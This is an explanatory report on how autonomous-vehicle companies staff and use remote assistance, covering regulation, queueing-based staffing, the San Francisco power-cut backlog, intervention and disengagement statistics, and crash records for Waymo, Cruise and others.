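Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. It has about 70 agents on duty at a time, according to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), and about half of all its agents work in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Markey's staff argue that a Philippine licence is no substitute for passing a US test, and that foreign centres may escape US rules on cybersecurity and data protection.

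Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places its cars serve, retrains them every six months and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry guidance on remote assistance. An audit of training and procedures does not measure how often agents answer correctly, and that figure would be more useful for judging cases like the one in Austin.

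California has since passed a law on remote staff, Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*). In July, the bill still covered both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation had objected that an earlier version put the same requirements on both, even though their tasks are so different.

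Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, mentions only remote drivers in his office's summary of the final version, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. These drivers must be in the United States and hold a US licence. If the summary is complete, the rule would apply to operators like Tesla's when they take direct control, but not to Waymo's agents in the Philippines. The law also requires companies to give first responders an on-site contact, and to disable a vehicle when a responder asks. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and stronger requirements for operator support from 2028.

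In March 2026, Markey promised a federal bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and for latency and reporting. In May, members of Congress proposed the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require driverless trucks' remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora already meets that requirement. In July, the federal government was still developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

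Rules about where agents work would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because that agent was in the United States. A rule aimed at such mistakes could require companies to report how often agents answer wrongly, or require a second answer before a car passes a possible school bus.

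## How many people does a fleet need, and what if every vehicle asks at once?

Asking a second agent about every possible school bus would double the work those questions create. Whether a company's staff can handle the extra work depends on how often its vehicles ask for help, how long an answer takes and how many people are on duty. Queueing theory, the mathematics call centres use to plan staffing, relates these numbers to how long a vehicle waits.

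### What 70 agents could answer

Waymo treated the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential in its letter to Senator Markey, but it has published enough to work out an average. In February 2026, it had roughly 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour.

Waymo doesn't say exactly how long agents take to answer a request. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could answer 120 requests an hour, and 70 agents could answer 8,400. That is a ceiling of one answer for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives, not an estimate of how often Waymo's cars get help. If an answer took 10 seconds, the ceiling would be about one per mile.

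The real number of answers is probably well below the ceiling, because some of the 70 agents handle collisions or check whether a car is clean. There could be more requests than answers, since Waymo's cars resolve most requests before an agent replies.

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a press report that cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. If each intervention took 30 seconds, a fleet with that rate and Waymo's mileage would keep 40 to 80 agents fully occupied. Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen, but doesn't say to what level.

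### Why agents need idle time

Requests come at uneven intervals, so some have to wait even if the team can handle the average number. The load is the average number of agents at work:

load = requests per second × seconds per request

With N agents, the requests that have to wait do so for an average of

wait = handling time / (N − load)

This formula, which appears in Technion's *Economies of Scale*, assumes that requests are independent and that handling times vary randomly. Another standard formula, Erlang C, gives the share of requests that have to wait. The table shows the results of both formulas for 70 agents who take an average of 30 seconds per answer.

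| Requests per hour | Agents busy on average | Requests that have to wait | Average wait of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 s |
| 7,200 | 60 | 15% | 3 s |
| 7,800 | 65 | 44% | 6 s |
| 8,280 | 69 | 86% | 30 s |

Between the last two rows, requests rise by 6% and the wait becomes five times as long. At 8,400 requests an hour or more, the queue keeps growing as long as that rate lasts.

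A large team needs proportionally fewer spare agents than a small one. If requests rise from 7,200 to 28,800 an hour, the load rises from 60 to 240, but the number of spare agents only has to double, from 10 to 20, to keep the same share of requests waiting. Those requests also wait half as long. The company needs 260 agents in total, instead of the 280 it would need if spare agents grew in proportion to the load.

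Waymo benefits from this effect because its agents work as one pool. They are based in four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, and if one fails, the others take over. But the separate certificates for each type of question divide the pool into smaller ones.

### Vehicles that cannot wait

A stopped car can usually wait a few seconds for an answer, but a car merging onto a motorway cannot. Hickert, Yan and Wu estimated how many remote supervisors such merges would require. They reconstructed a day of traffic from August 2018 at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. A merge needed a supervisor if the automated car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

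If nobody is free, the car merges unsupervised. The share of merges this happens to is

(Aᵏ / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!)

where A is the load and k is the number of supervisors. With a load of 8, a team of eight would miss 24% of the merges, and a team of 16 would miss 0.5%.

In a simulation of Los Angeles County where a quarter of the traffic was automated, an average of 8.1 supervisors were busy at a time, with a peak of 32. Giving every automated car its own supervisor would have taken 5,067 people at the peak, so sharing supervisors cut the number by more than 99%. The real reduction would be smaller, because the simulated supervisors took no breaks and needed no time between tasks.

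Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) had made a simpler estimate in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*. If each merge takes 60 seconds of a supervisor's time and each car merges once in an 18-minute trip, one person can cover 18 cars. This is also an upper limit, because it assumes the merges follow one another without gaps or overlaps.

### Which robot gets help first

When more robots need help than there are people free, the software has to choose which robots get it. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends interactive imitation learning to this case. At every step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays for a minimum time, and longer if the robot is still a high priority. A robot in a fleet, unlike a single robot, may score above the threshold and still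 get no help because other robots have higher scores.

The most successful version, C.U.R. (for "constraint, uncertainty, risk"), ranks robots in this order:

1. Robots that are stuck, for example after a fall, and need a person to reset them.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain, as measured by disagreement within an ensemble.
3. Robots that a separate network expects to get stuck soon.

Early in training, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots idle. The policy is still so poor that they would soon get stuck again, and the supervisors' time is better spent on demonstrations.

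Hoque and colleagues compare methods by their return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time)

M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. In the tests, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was counted in hundreds of steps. If ten people spend 50,000 steps helping 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 501, or about 0.40. If the robots needed half as much help to complete the same number of tasks, the return would be about 0.80. The measure counts a failure only by the time and tasks lost, so it suits warehouse robots better than self-driving cars.

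In simulation, ten supervisors looked after 100 robots. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other methods in all three tests, which involved a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand holding a cube. Its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. With the hand, its lead was smaller and it needed more resets than the other methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for the policy, so each reset gave the hand another chance to drop the cube.

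The lead was also small when two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which made the policy look uncertain when it needed no help. In the simulations, the supervisors were trained policies rather than people. The method also assumes that supervisors can instantly understand each new scene and switch between robots.

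Researchers call the number of robots one person can control the fan-out. If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs help for one, one person could in theory control ten. Limited attention lowers that number. In the card-game experiment, people had trouble watching just three robots. Hoque and colleagues describe work by Swamy and colleagues in which software learned a person's priorities from how they supervised four robots, then used those priorities to help the same person supervise 12.

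### The San Francisco power cut

The calculations so far assume that each vehicle's requests are independent of the others'. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In one day, they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

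In January, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo reported 1,593 stops during the peak of the outage, each lasting at least two minutes, in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's figures. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the number of cars may have been much lower, because Waymo counted stops and one car can stop several times.

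Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day except where the power was still out. Emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A San Francisco filing lists three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response.

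Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, though, because each car's request for confirmation was reasonable by itself, but the company had not prepared for so many at once.

### Why one threshold makes alarms arrive together

Cars in a fleet run the same software with the same threshold, so an event that raises one car's score tends to raise the others' too. Suppose 300 cars have scores that average 0.3 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a car asks for help when its score exceeds 0.6. Normally, 0.13% of the scores exceed the threshold at any moment, which is less than one car. If a power cut adds 0.25 to every score, 31% exceed it, and 93 cars ask for help at once.

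Waymo has not said that its cars use a learned score to decide when to ask for help, and a fixed rule about dark traffic lights would also make many cars ask at once. A low average false-alarm rate does not prevent this, because false alarms can cluster across a fleet, just as misses can.

Requests that arrive together need far more staff than the same number spread out. If each takes 30 seconds, 500 requests spread over an hour keep about four agents busy. If all 500 come at once, 70 free agents need more than three and a half minutes to get through them. Starting on every request within 30 seconds would take 250 agents.

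Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) prove a general version of this result in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*. When requests come in large batches, the number of staff needed grows in proportion to the size of the batches, but more slowly with how often they come. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), the Los Angeles area has about 2.1 times as much driving as the Minneapolis area but needs only 1.8 times as many agents. A company that treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people. Its agents may also be idle much of the time and still leave vehicles waiting.

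The paper's staffing totals are less useful. They assume one call for help every 5,205 or 11,154 miles, based on disengagement reports from 2018, but Cruise's remote interventions were over a thousand times as frequent. The paper's requests also came in batches because each car in trouble sent many simulated versions of its next few seconds to different people, not because many cars asked at once. The link between batch size and staffing does not depend on how often cars call for help or on what causes the batches.

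### Ways to shorten the queue

**Spare staff** help with ordinary variation. If the expected requests would keep 60 people busy, a team of 70 can absorb small surges. But if requests run 20% above the forecast, there is enough work for 72 people and the queue keeps growing. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* studies staffing when the average request rate is unpredictable. Hiring enough people for a citywide power cut would leave most of them idle on almost all other days.

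**Local rules** let the car decide without asking. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. The new rule takes few resources and prevents requests, but it also removes a second opinion when conditions are unusual. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop could be wrong. A rule also covers only events that engineers have foreseen.

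An agent's answer about one intersection could instead go to every car approaching it. That would turn dozens of requests into one, but a wrong answer would reach all those cars too.

**Better priorities** could let agents start with the most harmful blockages, such as a car in front of a fire station. Fleet-DAgger's ranking would need changes to do this, because it assumes that robots do not affect one another. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Agents may have to move such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

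A long wait does less harm if the car has a safe place to stop. A car at the kerb can wait ten minutes without blocking anyone, whereas a car stopped in an intersection causes trouble within seconds. It would help if cars requested confirmation before reaching the intersection, while they could still pull over. But they may not be able to reach the kerb in dense traffic, and hundreds of waiting cars could fill the available space.

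**Pausing service** limits the number of new requests. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are too busy, according to its letter to Markey. Waymo paused service in December only after its cars had added to the congestion. A company could pause sooner by setting a limit on the queue. With 70 agents and 30-second answers, every 140 requests in the queue add a minute to the wait, so the company could stop sending out cars once 70 requests are waiting, when the wait reaches half a minute. Cars already on the road would still have to park or return to a depot, and their passengers would need another way home. In May 2026, Waymo gave the state regulator its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

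The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the streets. Extra agents and better priorities cannot help cars that lose their connection. Those cars can rely only on rules stored on board and their own ability to find a safe place to stop.

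## What do intervention records show about reliability?

Companies often cite a falling rate of interventions as evidence that their vehicles are becoming more reliable. An intervention record lists the times when the score triggered a handover or a person stepped in. It mixes necessary interventions with false alarms, because nobody can observe what the vehicle would have done without the intervention. If an intervention was needed but didn't happen, the record has no entry, and people learn of the miss only through a crash, a traffic violation or a complaint.

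The rate of help requests can fall for several reasons. The invented figures below describe a fleet that drives 100,000 miles and at first makes 500 requests for help. Each of the three changes halves that number.

| | Failures if nobody helped | Correct alarms | False alarms | Requests | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 410 | 500 | 10 |
| Better policy | 50 | 45 | 205 | 250 | 5 |
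| Easier roads | 50 | 45 | 205 | 250 | 5 |
| Less sensitive gate | 100 | 70 | 180 | 250 | 30 |

The log contains 250 requests whether the policy improved, the roads got easier, or the gate became less sensitive, but the less sensitive gate triples the number of mistakes the cars make without asking. The better policy and the easier roads give identical numbers, and the difference would appear only when the cars returned to the harder roads. To tell the three cases apart, an outsider would need to know where the cars drove, whether the threshold had changed, and how many mistakes the cars made without asking.

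Reviewers could estimate the last of these by checking a random sample of driving in which the gate did not fire. If they found no failures in 3,000 miles, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 1,000 miles. But in the example, even the less sensitive gate misses only one failure every 3,333 miles, so the sample would have to be much larger.

### California's disengagement reports

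The best-known intervention records come from California, which has required companies to report disengagements in road tests since 2014. The old rule (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*) defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car with nobody at the wheel, switching off the technology counted as a disengagement if safety required it.

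Disengagement reports leave out most of what happens in a robotaxi service. A car that gets remote assistance stays in autonomous mode, so its request for help is not a disengagement. The reporting rule also applied only to tests, not to driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer driverless rides commercially. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's driving at 61.5 million miles since 2023. All companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

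Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, from a campaign group, gives these figures for that year.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The group used Nuro's result to argue that the company was not ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The Robot Report says this is because companies report their own figures and the figures don't reflect the kind of driving. A company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown. Chance also matters when the numbers are small. With 20 disengagements, Zoox's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000.

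Companies have also disagreed about what to count. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The California DMV's old definition covered failures and takeovers needed for safety, but its *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would have looked more reliable.

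Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, but Waymo's figures are still hard to interpret.

| Year of testing | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | About 8,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Waymo's disengagements rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021. The 2020 figure comes from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Waymo attributed the increase to adding a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-Pace, according to a Verge article reposted on techyes.pages.dev.

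Waymo's figure in the table was worse in 2025 than in 2020, probably because of what the company was testing rather than because its cars had become less reliable. By 2025 it was running a large driverless service. Companies tend to test what is new, such as unfinished software, another vehicle or an unfamiliar district, while driving they have mastered moves to a deployment permit and is no longer counted. The same may apply to Nuro, whose figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while it was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid.

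Testing has also shifted toward cars with no test driver. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports about 553,000 driverless test miles for the year to November 2024. The following year the figure was 4.19 million, nearly half of all test miles. Driverless cars have no test driver to take over as a precaution, so this shift alone could lower the number of disengagements.

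### What California counts now

The DMV has given up on the measure. It explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". New rules, which it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), took effect in part on 28 April 2026, with other provisions following in stages. Besides crashes and miles driven, they cover four kinds of event:

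- **System failures**, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that keeps the system from driving reliably, when a test driver has to take over.
- **Immobilisations**, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck.
- **Hard braking** during tests, on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. The car must brake at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lose at least 3 metres per second.
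- **Traffic violations** for which police issue a notice to the company.

These measures provide more information about a gate than disengagements did. A gate that fires too readily may leave cars stuck or make them brake unnecessarily, while a violation can reveal that the gate failed to fire when it should have. But if a car misreads a row of traffic cones while all its parts are working, that may not count as a system failure, so the mistake might be recorded only if a police officer noticed it. The DMV's announcements also do not list requests for remote assistance among the new measures.

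Reporting rules may influence how companies set their thresholds. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying for its first permit to deploy driverless cars must report immobilisations and hard braking from the previous 12 months. A company can reduce both by making the car less ready to stop. Counting violations and crashes as well should discourage this, but crashes are rare and police see only some of the violations.

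### How often cars get remote help

Cruise is the only large operator to have given a public figure for remote help. It did so in November 2023, after *The New York Times* reported one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise told CNBC that its cars asked for help about once every four to five miles. Vogt added that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked at them and many others were quick confirmations.

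The two figures are consistent. At an average of 12 mph, a car takes 22.5 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is 27 to 54 seconds of assistance per request.

Cruise's disengagement reports bear little relation to how often its cars requested help. Crowe gives Cruise's 2020 rate as one disengagement per 28,520 miles, over 6,000 times as far as the cars later drove between requests for help. The years and driving conditions differ, but not enough to explain the gap. Someone who read only the disengagement reports could have concluded that the cars hardly needed people.

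Vogt also wrote that the rate was already so low that reducing it much further would bring little financial benefit. The rate therefore depended on both what help cost the company and what the cars could do.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked in 2026 refused to say how often their cars ask agents for help. A car that asks early and often may be safer than one that rarely asks, so the argument by Markey's office that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy is too simple. Waymo's objection to raw counts is a reason to publish more detail, such as the type of road, the share of requests that the car resolved itself and the share that agents answered wrongly. A raw count would have recorded the Austin school-bus question only as a request that an agent answered.

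### Delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has been more open about its pavement robots. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports figures that the company announced in December 2026. They come from the company's own data, not an independent study.

The 99.2% is a share of distance, not of journeys. A robot could need help for 16 metres of every 2-kilometre trip and still reach 99.2%. Stopping to wait for permission to go on might not lower the figure at all, because the robot covers no distance while it waits.

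The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves and about 56 kilometres with human help. At a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour, an operator would need 14 hours a month to move them those 56 kilometres. The service runs 14 hours a day, so this would take about 3% of one person's time. That makes it plausible that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, compared with two or three at the start.

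Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level since the service began in February 2025. The average distance per order grew by 17% over much of that time, so interventions per kilometre have probably fallen further, to roughly a ninth. The company does not say how many interventions there were at either point.

Some of the improvement is probably real, because the robots now use data from their deliveries to update their maps with roadworks and other changes. But Woowa Brothers also changed who decides when a robot needs help. Operators used to watch every robot continuously and could step in at the first sign of trouble. Now an operator gets a task only when the system flags a robot as needing help. In terms from interactive imitation learning, the service went from human-gated to robot-gated. Interventions would fall after such a change even if the robots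 had not improved, because nobody is watching for trouble that the system fails to flag. Lee reports customer satisfaction of 93% but gives no figures for collisions or blocked pavements, which could reveal such misses.

In the United States, Serve Robotics has replaced hand-written navigation rules with a learned policy. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the early rollout cut supervisors' interventions by a third and made robots over 50% faster in crowded places. The effect on supervisors' workload depends on whether the first figure is per kilometre or per hour. A robot that needs a third fewer interventions per kilometre but drives 50% faster needs as many per hour as before.

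### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath it. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some kinds of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

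According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them.

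The car detected that something had gone wrong, but the software chose the wrong fallback because that choice depended on the same faulty picture of the scene as the rest of the software. The verified controllers in the Simplex architecture have the same weakness when the state estimate is wrong. A record that counted successful pull-overs could have included this one until the car stopped short.

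Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes cover enough miles to reveal a fault that causes crashes so rarely.

The aftermath also showed how much regulators depend on companies' own records. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, without the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the California State Assembly notes that the company lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA did leave out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

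### Closed lanes and police officers

In 2026, several Waymo cars kept driving when they should have stopped or turned away. Three entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

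This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company then paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault. If each car had an independent 1% chance of failing to recognise a closure, all three would fail only once in a million times. But failures can cluster across a fleet, so a road crew could face several robotaxis in a row even if the average failure rate is low.

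The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 involving a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while workers clear debris. A Waymo tried to drive past the police car. A novelty score might not have helped, because a police car and an empty lane are both familiar sights. The meaning of the manoeuvre was unusual, though human drivers usually understand it even the first time they see it.

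On 20 November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Such junctions had already been a risk during the San Francisco power cut, when police directed traffic at some dark intersections. Hogan expects the company to work through such problems one recall at a time. Recalls can fix situations that engineers have already identified, but a gate is most useful in situations they have not yet identified.

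The public accounts do not show whether any of these cars sent a help request first. If one did, and an agent told it to continue, the mistake resembles the one in Austin, and agents need to give better answers. If it sent no request, the gate failed to detect the problem, and more or better-trained agents would have made no difference. Waymo's request logs would settle the question, which is a stronger reason to disclose them than curiosity about how autonomous the cars are.

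Regulators now have more targeted options than they had with Cruise. California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, speeds or locations, and the freeway ban still allowed Waymo to drive on city streets.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these incidents, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but much of the crash data comes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so other researchers can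 check it.

Crashes are a better measure of safety than interventions because they are what people want to avoid. A company also cannot lower its crash rate by making the gate less sensitive so that its cars hand over control less often, and doing so could raise the rate.

The crash rate measures the whole system. A car may avoid a crash because the policy drove well, because the gate stopped it in time, because an agent gave good advice or because another driver swerved. A fleet with an excellent policy and a useless gate could therefore have the same crash rate as one with a mediocre policy and an excellent gate. The two fleets would behave differently in a new city or an unusual emergency, where the policy is weaker and the car relies more on the gate to stop it.

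The study covers driving on ordinary streets. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the study's data ended, so the results do not address the DMV's concern about freeways. The Route 101 incident would not change a crash rate either, because the cars hit nothing.

Rare faults in a fallback are hard to find this way too. At the rate Cruise estimated for its own cars, 56.7 million miles would include about one to six crashes like the one in San Francisco. A few more injuries might be hard to tell from chance, and an otherwise careful fleet would still compare well with human drivers.

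Judging the gate separately would require knowing what would have happened without it. Chen compared the same simulated situations with and without a handover. A robotaxi company could similarly use its logs to simulate what each car would have done if it had been unable to request help, then count how many requests prevented a crash or a violation. The count would estimate the gate's own effect, though simulated traffic may not react as real drivers would.
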